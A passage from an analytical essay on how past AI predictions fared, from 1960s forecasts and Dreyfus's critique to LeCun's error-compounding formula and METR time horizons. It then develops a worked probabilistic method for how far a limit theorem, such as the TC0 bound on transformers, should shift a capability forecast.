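Some of these predictions were milder than people now remember. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many of them to their original sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, dates Simon's "twenty years" sentence to 1960, although people often cite it from a 1965 book. He notes that Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as rough manual work and face-to-face services. If a machine is ten times as productive as a person in an office but only twice as productive in a garden, it may still make sense to leave the garden to the person. This makes Simon's economic forecast milder, but he still predicted that machines would be technically capable of any work within twenty years, and they were not.

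Muehlhauser also doubts a more extreme quotation. In 1970, Life magazine reported that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article contains obvious errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". The quotation should therefore not count as a failed prediction.

Other researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later still. Good moved his own date back. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and by 1970 he guessed about 1994, so his expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24.

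### Claims about what computers could not do

Dreyfus, a philosopher, thought AI research had a pattern of dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulty. He attributed this to three human abilities that computers lack: staying vaguely aware of things outside one's focus, distinguishing essential features from accidental ones, and coping with ambiguity without first resolving it. He sorted tasks into four areas according to whether they need these abilities.

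| Area | Examples | What Dreyfus expected of digital computers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | word-by-word dictionaries | success | success |
| Simple formal tasks | logic, checkers, reading a typed page | success | success |
| Complex formal tasks | chess, go | success only to a small extent | programs beat the world's best players at both |
| Informal tasks | translation, riddles, recognising varied and distorted patterns | failure | neural networks do all of these, though they still make mistakes |

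Whether Dreyfus was right depends on what he meant by a digital computer. Muehlhauser judges that his criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, and that he often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with those methods. On that reading, he predicted that hand-written rules would not produce good translation, and they didn't. But he also wrote that machines for informal tasks "could not be digital computers", and today's translation systems run on digital computers. He had generalized from one class of models to a much larger category, as readers of *Perceptrons* did a few years later.

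Dreyfus was more clearly wrong about chess. He thought that strong play required a global intuition of the board, because people play that way, but programs became strong mainly by searching more positions. In 1967 a program written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT beat him.

Dreyfus also answered the opposite argument, that nobody had proved a limit. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had written in a 1963 anthology that "no proof or theorem has ever been advanced" showing an insurmountable obstacle to human-level machines. Dreyfus replied that a fifteenth-century alchemist could have defended the search for the philosopher's stone in the same words. He was right that the absence of an impossibility proof is very weak evidence that a method will work, since there was also no proven limit on the chess program that lost to a ten-year-old.

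Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made a more careful forecast in 1963. He wrote that simulating networks of neurons was important in the long run, but that he did not expect spectacular results "within the next decade or two" without a breakthrough in neurophysiology. He was right about the timing, since there were no spectacular results by 1983, but wrong about what was missing. The breakthrough that eventually came was a training method and more computing power, with little help from neurophysiology. In 1961 he had also suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a machine in which no single component had a simple, describable function. That is a fair description of large neural networks, although they run on the ordinary computers he thought unsuitable.

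Two official reports had more immediate effects. In 1966 an American advisory committee found that no machine could translate general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect", and the government cancelled its funding for machine translation. The committee was right about the immediate future. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the British government and stressed the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as problems get larger. This was why the chess forecasts had failed. The government ended support for AI research at all but two universities. Lighthill had identified a real weakness of general-purpose search, but it did not rule out commercial uses of AI, which appeared within about ten years. By 1986 a program that configured computer orders was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year.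 It avoided the explosion by using expert rules for one narrow task.

### Theorems about every machine

A few sceptics argued from mathematics. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the librarian Mortimer Taube each appealed to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. According to the theorem, if a consistent formal system includes basic arithmetic and a program could list its rules, there is a true statement in the system's language that the system cannot prove. Lucas thought that people can see that these statements are true and machines cannot.

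Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, point out that Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem tacitly assumes that a program running on a real machine behaves like an ideal logical system. People cope with being inconsistent, and a program might too. Nobody has written down a Gödel sentence for a human being, so nobody knows whether people would recognise its truth. Armstrong and Sotala replace Lucas's conclusion with the more modest one that self-reference will cause problems programmers have to handle.

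The "No Free Lunch" theorems show that no method does better than average across all possible problems. In 2008 Bruce Edmonds used them to argue that there is no universal intelligence. Armstrong and Sotala conclude that the theorems put almost no constraint on the future of AI, although they seem at first to rule out human-level AI. A program could outperform people in every situation a person will ever meet while doing poorly on problems that never arise. The theorems also apply to brains, so they can't show that brains will keep an advantage over machines.

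### Neural networks in 2007 and 2008

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, dismissed neural networks shortly before they began to succeed. In 2007 he mocked outsiders for treating them as a revolutionary new idea and noted that three decades had passed without general intelligence. In *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, a 2008 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that they had also been "failing" to produce real AI for 30 years. Replying to a commenter using the name Marvin Minsky, he said he was "no fan of neurons". In 2012 a neural network won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin.

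Readers still argue about what he claimed. His defenders say he was attacking the marketing of neural networks and the idea that anything resembling a brain must become intelligent. They can point out that right after the remark about 30 years, he wrote that this fact alone did not justify any particular conclusion. His critics reply that nobody who expected neural networks to succeed would have written these posts. The critics seem right about his expectations, but he gave no date, task or probability, so the posts can't be scored as a forecast. If he meant the remark about 30 years to discourage, he made the reverse of Simon and Newell's mistake by extrapolating from early failure.

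In the same post, Yudkowsky wrote that if he hadn't known the history, he would have guessed that getting from the perceptron to backpropagation would take a couple of hours, or three days at most. By his count it took 17 years. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that needs only work and money, which people predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new insight, which they predict badly. Getting past a formal limit often depends on a new insight.

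### Errors that compound

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has offered a short mathematical argument against language models. In slides for a talk at Harvard in March 2024, LeCun (2024) wrote that autoregressive models, which generate text one token at a time, "are doomed". Let e be the probability that any token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

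P = (1 − e)ⁿ.

Dziri and colleagues had applied the same formula to reasoning steps, and LeCun's slide refers to their paper. With e = 0.01, P is again about 37% for 100 tokens and falls to about 0.004% for 1,000. Miranda (2026) notes in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that P halves about every 70 tokens at this value of e.

The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about its assumptions. Miranda lists three: e is the same for every token, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. LeCun has acknowledged the independence assumption. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a version of the slide with the words "assuming independence of errors", and Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun called this a strong assumption in an interview.

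To see how much the first two assumptions matter, suppose a model makes no errors on half of all questions and gets 2% of tokens wrong on the other half. Its average error rate is still 1%, but its chance of a correct 1,000-token answer is about 50% instead of 0.004%, because all the errors fall in half of the questions.

Recovery matters even more. Suppose that a model on the right track goes wrong with probability e at each token, and that a model that has gone wrong corrects itself with probability r. The probability that it is on the right track after n tokens is

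r/(e + r) + (e/(e + r))·(1 − e − r)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks towards zero, so the probability levels off at r/(e + r).

| Tokens | No recovery, e = 0.01 | Recovery, e = 0.01 and r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 92% |
| 100 | 37% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 83% |

These rates are invented, and recovery works only if the model detects its errors. A reliable outside checker also helps, as in mathematics. If each attempt has a 37% chance of success, five independent attempts have about a 90% chance of producing at least one success.

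LeCun could reply that recovery is impossible by definition, because he defined e as the probability of permanently leaving the set of correct answers. But then e is not the rate at which a model writes something false. A model that can write "that was wrong" and start again makes hardly any errors it can't recover from, as long as only the final answer counts. The formula is more realistic where every token counts, for example when a program carries out each command as soon as the model writes it, without checking it first.

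LeCun's prediction specified no deadline or task, and it allowed for a "major redesign" without defining one. Today's reasoning models still generate text one token at a time, but training them to check and correct long solutions might count as a redesign. Brown University (2026) reported in April that he still sees language models as essentially a dead end. The Decoder describes a debate in which his opponent pointed to models that solve Math Olympiad problems, while LeCun again criticised their autoregressive design. He also argued that they lack a basic understanding of physical reality, an objection that does not depend on the formula.

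### How long models can work without failing

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, provides the most relevant measurements. It records how long skilled people take to complete a range of tasks, then estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. The first two horizons below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the third from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and the fourth from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). The last column shows the failure rate per minute of human work that would produce each horizon if LeCun's formula held.

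| Model | 50% time horizon | Implied failure rate per minute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 18% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 minutes | 0.32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 0.10% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version, 2026) | at least 16 hours | at most 0.07% |

Even if the formula described each model perfectly, the error rate e would have fallen by a factor of about 200 in three years, and the formula does not limit how far e can fall. Under the formula, halving a small e roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete with the same reliability.

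METR warns that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. A 50% success rate is also too low for many uses. These problems affect the exact trend much more than the overall increase, since a 20% correction is small compared with a factor of 200.

### Forecasts that someone scored

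Famous predictions are a poor sample, and a few researchers have tried to study predictions more systematically. Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The predictions often differed by 50 years, and 34 of them put its arrival 16 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern, so the fact that many people predict "about 20 years" is little reason to believe it.

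Their best-known finding, that experts predict no differently from non-experts, was a mistake. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, they had misread a spreadsheet column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, and they accepted the correction. In Armstrong's revised figures, 54% of predictions by people working on general AI put its arrival 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of predictions by other AI researchers. People may choose to work on general AI partly because they expect it soon, so the gap doesn't show which group knows more.

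Forecasts about particular tasks are easier to check. Levermore (2023) compared a 2016 survey of AI researchers with what had happened since, and judged that text generation and coding had advanced faster than the researchers expected, while game playing and robotics had advanced more slowly. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* includes a table of survey forecasts with an example of each. Researchers expected a machine to write simple Python programs in 2026 and to fold laundry as well as the best people in about 2021. Machines were writing such programs in 2021, but had not yet matched the best people at folding laundry when the magazine compiled its table.

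In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, arranged for professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), Steinhardt's review of the results, reports that the combined forecast for June 2022 was about 13% and the actual score was about 50%. Google's language model Minerva reached that score by writing out its steps and choosing the most common answer from many attempts. The forecasters had underestimated how much a model could gain from extra steps and attempts. But progress was slower than they expected on a test of robustness to deliberately altered images.

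Underestimates of this kind have continued. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But benchmarks cover only part of what forecasters care about, and developers may work harder on skills that benchmarks measure.

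Optimists about the pace of AI progress have also been wrong recently. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its early predictions in 2026, they found that progress had been slower than in the scenario. The unfavourable result is more believable because they were grading their own work. Their grading covers less than a year of the scenario, and its most dramatic events come later.

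### Which predictions people remember

The optimistic ten-year and twenty-year forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s failed, while several short-range benchmark forecasts of the 2020s were too cautious. These cases don't show that either optimists or sceptics are generally more accurate. The direction of the error may depend more on the period, the length of the forecast and the kind of task than on the forecasters' attitude.

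The collections are also unrepresentative. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of a set of 65 individual forecasts of human-level AI came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Most early papers made no forecast, perhaps because their authors were more cautious than Simon. People also tend to repeat the predictions that look silliest in hindsight.

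Comparing hit rates is unfair to the sceptics too. A prediction that something will happen within ten years can be judged by the end of those ten years. A prediction that it will never happen can be proved wrong at any time but never confirmed, so the only such predictions that have been settled are the wrong ones. A fair comparison would need sceptical forecasts with deadlines, such as Shannon's, and there are few of those.

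No study appears to have scored predictions based on formal limits as a group. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyses five cases in detail, including Dreyfus's critique, but none rests on a theorem about a model class. Anyone compiling such predictions would have to decide which ones count. Minsky and Papert's judgement that multilayer networks would prove sterile went beyond their theorems, and LeCun's formula is a simple probability model, not a proof about what transformers can compute. Even a collection of clear cases might be too small to be useful. If three of four such predictions had failed, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate would run from about 19% to 99%.

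## How far a limit should move a forecast

Nobody has scored these predictions as a group, so a forecaster can't look up how often predicting failure from a limit theorem has proved correct. The forecaster can instead split the forecast into parts and estimate each one. The probabilities in the examples below are illustrative.

### Four branches

Suppose that before hearing of a theorem, a forecaster gives an approach a 0.40 chance of reaching some capability by a certain date. The effect of the theorem depends on two more numbers:

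- U, the chance that the system people build by then still satisfies the theorem's premises
- N, the chance that the capability needs the excluded function, at the input sizes and accuracy the forecast is about

The theorem rules out success only where both conditions hold. Assume for now that U and N are independent and that the 0.40 applied equally in every branch. With U = 0.3 and N = 0.5, the calculation is:

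| Branch | Probability | Chance of success after the theorem | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises hold, capability needs the function | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Premises hold, capability doesn't need it | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Premises dropped, capability needs the function | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Premises dropped, capability doesn't need it | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.14 |

The contributions add up to 0.34. In general, the forecast becomes 0.40 × (1 − UN). With U = 0.9 and N = 0.9, it is 0.40 × 0.19 = 0.076, so the same proof can lower the forecast by 6 percentage points or by 32, depending on U and N.

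If either U or N is low, the other has little effect on the forecast. For example, if U is 0.05, the theorem can lower the forecast by at most 0.02, so two people who agree on that value of U have little reason to argue about N.

### When U and N are related

If the two conditions aren't independent, the forecast is 0.40 × (1 − J), where J is the chance that both hold. J is at most the smaller of U and N, and at least U + N − 1, or 0 if that is negative. With U = 0.3 and N = 0.5, the forecast can be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.40. With U and N both at 0.9, it is between 0.04 and 0.08.

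Developers who find that a valuable task needs the excluded function have a reason to drop a premise, which lowers J. Suppose U is 0.2 if the task needs the function and 0.4 if it doesn't. With N = 0.5, U is still 0.3 overall, but J falls from 0.15 to 0.10 and the forecast is 0.36. A shared constraint can raise J instead. For example, a robot's controller may have to respond within milliseconds, which limits it to one pass through a network. It may also have to follow many moving objects, which is hard to do in one pass.

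The assumption of a 0.40 chance of success in every branch also needs checking. A forecaster may already have given success only a small chance, perhaps 0.10, in the branch that the theorem eliminates. With U = 0.3, N = 0.5 and an overall prior of 0.40, the theorem lowers the forecast only to 0.385. With U and N at 0.9, the 0.10 and the 0.40 would be inconsistent, because even certain success in the other three branches would give an overall chance of only 0.27. A forecaster who holds both should ask whether 0.40 was a reasonable prior.

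### Adding time

U falls over time if researchers are looking for a way to drop the premises. If they have a 5% chance each year of finding the extension that the capability needs, they find it within t years with probability 1 − 0.95^t. The last column below uses N = 0.9 and keeps the prior at 0.40 for every date to isolate the effect of the limit. A real prior would rise with the length of the forecast.

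| Years | Chance that someone has found the extension | U | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.37 |

The limit lowers the chance that the capability arrives within five years by 28 percentage points, but lowers the chance that it arrives within fifty years by only 3. A limit can therefore affect when we should expect a capability much more than whether we should expect it at all. Development time adds to the delay. If an extension takes another five years to work at scale, the chance of having it in use within ten years falls from 0.40 to 0.23.

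A constant 5% also assumes that an acceptable extension exists. Suppose the forecaster instead thinks there is a 50% chance that one exists and that, if it does, the chance of discovering it is 10% each year. The chance of finding one within 20 years is 0.44, and it never exceeds 0.50 however long the search lasts. Ten years without success would raise the chance that no extension exists from 0.50 to 0.74.

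### A forecast made in 1969

Someone in 1969 could have made the same calculation to forecast whether a neural network would recognise ordinary objects in photographs by 1979 or by 1989. Nobody had found a reliable way to train hidden layers in most of a decade, so 5% a year was a defensible guess for the chance of finding one, though shrinking budgets were a reason to go lower. N was high, perhaps 0.8, because picking out an object resembles the connectedness problem. Adding up local evidence looked much more adequate for recognising printed characters that always appear in the same position, so N for that task might have been 0.2.

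| Task | N | Forecast for 1979 | Forecast for 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs | 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Printed characters in a fixed position | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

*Perceptrons* accounts for only part of the drop from 0.40, since specialists already knew about XOR and the missing training method. The book's new evidence was that simple detectors also couldn't handle tasks such as connectedness. If that raised N for photographs from 0.6 to 0.8, it lowered the 1979 forecast from 0.26 to 0.21. But a reader who believed the theorems covered every neural network would have set U to 1 and arrived at 0.08 for both dates. For 1979, that misreading would have lowered the forecast by a further 13 points, more than twice the effect of the theorems.

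Backpropagation reached a wide audience 17 years later. The chance of a first success in exactly the 17th year is 1.4% at a rate of 2% a year, 2.2% at 5%, and 1.9% at 10%, so this one case hardly helps to choose between the rates.

### A current limit on transformers

The same method applies to the theorem that a transformer can solve only problems in TC0 in one pass. Suppose the forecast is that a leading AI system in 2029 will keep an accurate record of every change in a large software project. Leading systems already write intermediate text and run programs, so U might be 0.03. Even with N = 0.8, the forecast stays at 0.39. The extension already exists, so we add no delay.

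For a product that has to answer immediately from a long log of changes, U might be 0.9. If N is 0.8, the forecast falls to 0.11. If the log never contains more than a few dozen changes, trained networks of ordinary depth may well handle it, so N might be 0.1, which would make the forecast 0.36.

Some theorems apply to practically every system but hardly matter for a forecast. For example, a system that writes out only polynomially many steps can solve only problems in P, but few jobs require exact answers to large problems outside P in every case.

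Concluding that one pass is not enough for tracking changes also requires assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ. If that assumption has probability c, independent of the rest, the theorem rules out success with probability c × J. Recent events are a reason not to set c at 1. Since 1999, many proofs have relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Under ETH, finding out whether any assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a formula of a certain simple type takes time that grows exponentially with n. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic independently announced algorithms in October 2026 that refute ETH. Two other standard conjectures were refuted the same month. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results*, OpenAI said its proof had been verified in Lean,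 a language for checking proofs by computer.

The practical damage seems small so far. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

For a million variables, the exponent is about 97% of n, if we ignore the constant hidden by the O and take logarithms to base 2. Brunner and colleagues show that many limits based on ETH still hold in a slightly weaker form under a hypothesis from 1990 that the new algorithms don't contradict. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm can solve such problems in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), where L is the length of the input and ε is any fixed positive number.

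The refutation of ETH shows that a conjecture can be standard for decades and still be false, though it isn't direct evidence that TC0 equals NC1. For the product that must answer immediately from a long log, lowering c from 0.99 to 0.80 raises the forecast from 0.11 to 0.17. Halving U instead raises it to 0.26, so the forecast still depends more on the premises than on the conjecture.

### Results that people already expected

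So far the calculations have treated the theorem as news. Suppose instead that a forecaster already gave the limit a probability q before anyone proved it, and would give the approach a 0.40 chance of success if there were no limit. The forecast before the proof should then have been 0.40 × (1 − qJ). With J = 0.81, the possibilities are:

| q | Forecast before | After a proof of the limit | After a proof that there is no limit |
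|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.076 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.076 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.092 | 0.076 | 0.40 |

A forecaster who was 95% sure of the limit should lower the forecast by less than 2 points when the proof appears, and one who was certain shouldn't change it at all. But if someone finds a model in the class that computes the function, the first forecaster should raise the forecast by 31 points. The possible drop and rise cancel out when weighted by their probabilities. It is therefore inconsistent to expect future research on limits to lower a forecast on average, and anyone who does expect this should lower the forecast now.

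The TC0 limit on transformers dates from 2022. A new paper showing that one more task lies outside TC0 may affect forecasts that involve that task, but it isn't further evidence against transformers in general. The paper can still be useful if it gives the input size at which transformers begin to fail.

### Why proofs concern weak classes

Researchers prove limits where they can, which is mostly for weak classes, so a method with no known limit may not be more powerful than a method with several. *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (Williams, 2011) describes the order in which the proofs came.

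After the proof that AC0 circuits can't compute parity, researchers added gates that compute parity directly. In 1987 Alexander Razborov proved that computing majority with these circuits still takes exponentially many gates, and Roman Smolensky proved similar limits for gates that count modulo any prime number. But for more than 20 years, nobody could even rule out that small circuits with gates that count modulo 6 could solve every problem in NEXP, a large class of problems whose solutions can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

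Williams finally proved that a certain hard problem in NEXP has no small ACC0 circuits, which can include gates that count modulo any fixed number. Such circuits would lead to an algorithm that solves the problem slightly faster than an established lower bound on its running time allows.

ACC0 is contained in TC0, for which the corresponding statement remains unproved. If each input length may have its own circuit, unrelated to the others, no one has ruled out that small TC0 circuits can solve every problem in NEXP. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) listed this as a "Big Open Problem" in slides from April. If one simple procedure has to generate the circuits for all lengths, as in the theorem about transformers, TC0 lies within P and so cannot solve everything in NEXP, which is known to contain problems outside P.

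| Circuits | What researchers have proved |
|---|---|
| AC0 | parity needs exponentially many gates |
| AC0 plus gates that count modulo one prime | counting modulo a different prime needs exponentially many gates |
| ACC0 | some problem in NEXP needs more than polynomially many gates |
| TC0, any fixed number of layers (as of 2017) | some problems need slightly more wires than inputs |
| No restriction on depth | some problem in P needs about 3.5 gates per input |

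The TC0 bound in the table comes from *Quantified Derandomization of Linear Threshold Circuits* (2017), which gives it as n^(1+exp(−d)) wires for d layers. Taken literally, that is about 1,000,600 wires for ten layers and a million inputs. Bounds are hard to prove even for two layers. The best ones stayed below n² gates for a decade, until *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (2026) went beyond that.

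*A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the last row. It also notes that the algorithm that refuted ETH produced a new limit, because faster algorithms can imply limits on circuits, as in Williams's proof. The new limit is the first bound for E^NP, a very large class, that grows faster than the number of inputs, but only by a factor of √log n, about 3 for a thousand inputs.

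The proved bounds are small even though hard functions are common. *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (2025) points out that the vast majority of functions need exponentially large circuits. For example, a yes-or-no function of 30 bits is a list of 2³⁰ answers, or about 1.07 billion bits. Describing a circuit with 20 million two-input gates takes about 1.05 billion bits, so there are far fewer such circuits than functions, and most functions need more than 20 million gates. The proved bound of 3.5 gates per input comes to 105 gates for 30 inputs.

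A problem can have a proved limit for a weak class of methods and none for a stronger class. For example, suppose we have two lists of n strings of 0s and 1s, and want to know whether some string in the first list and some string in the second have no 1 in the same position. Comparing every pair takes about n² comparisons. Chukhin proves that a three-layer circuit of "and" and "or" gates needs at least a constant times n² wires, even for fairly short strings. But nobody knows whether an ordinary algorithm could do much better than comparing every pair.

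Guo presents a limit on computing modular exponentiation as the strongest unconditional progress towards showing that transformers can't do modular arithmetic. The proof covers circuits that count modulo a prime, for which researchers already had strong limits in 1987. It does not cover TC0.

The absence of a limit theorem is poor evidence of a class's power when limits on that class are hard to prove. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a class can't compute some function. If a weak class can't compute it, the probability that researchers would have proved this by now might be 0.80. For a strong class, that probability might be 0.02. If no proof has appeared, the chance that the class can compute the function rises from 0.50 to 0.83 for the weak class, but only to 0.505 for the strong one. In 1969 nobody had a theorem against symbolic AI comparable to those against perceptrons, perhaps largely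 because limits on arbitrary programs are so hard to prove. Symbolic AI's lack of known limits was therefore little reason to prefer it to perceptrons.

### Values for the three views

The three views of limit theorems can be expressed as different values of U and N. For a new theorem with no known way around it, they might be:

| View | U | N | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits should lower confidence substantially | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
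| Limits should hardly lower it | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.39 |
| Limits matter only for versions that keep the premises | 1 for those versions, 0 for others | 0.7 | 0.12 for those versions, 0.40 for others |

People who hold the first view expect successors to share the weakness, so they in effect treat U as the chance that the future system has the same limit, whether or not anyone can prove it. The third view gives two forecasts, and someone deciding whether to fund the whole programme still has to weight them. If versions that keep the premises have a combined probability of 30%, the overall forecast is 0.32.

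If developers adopt a low-overhead repair, U should fall. A repair that has only been published is weaker evidence, as the slow adoption of negative eigenvalues showed. Years of well-funded search without a repair should raise U. If systems that don't meet the premises keep failing at the same task, that supports the broader claim behind the first view.

The clearest evidence about N, the probability that a practical task needs the function the limit rules out, would be a system that satisfies the limit's premises and performs the task at the required size and accuracy. N for that task would then be close to zero. A failure is less informative, because the system's training may have caused it. If N is 0.5 and a system that satisfies the premises would fail 60% of the time even when the task doesn't need the function, a failure raises N only to 0.63.

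*AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025), a post on a complexity theory blog, argues that recent AI has shown that circuits like those in TC0 are far more powerful than anyone expected. If so, N should be lower for many tasks. But a commenter objects that language models can also write programs with loops, which a fixed-depth circuit doesn't have. A model's performance is direct evidence of what TC0 circuits can do only when the model works in a single pass, without tools.

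Researchers can also test whether a practical task needs the excluded function by training two similar models, only one of which can express it, and comparing them on the task. If the more expressive model does no better, the task probably doesn't need the function at the size tested, or training hasn't taught the model to use it.
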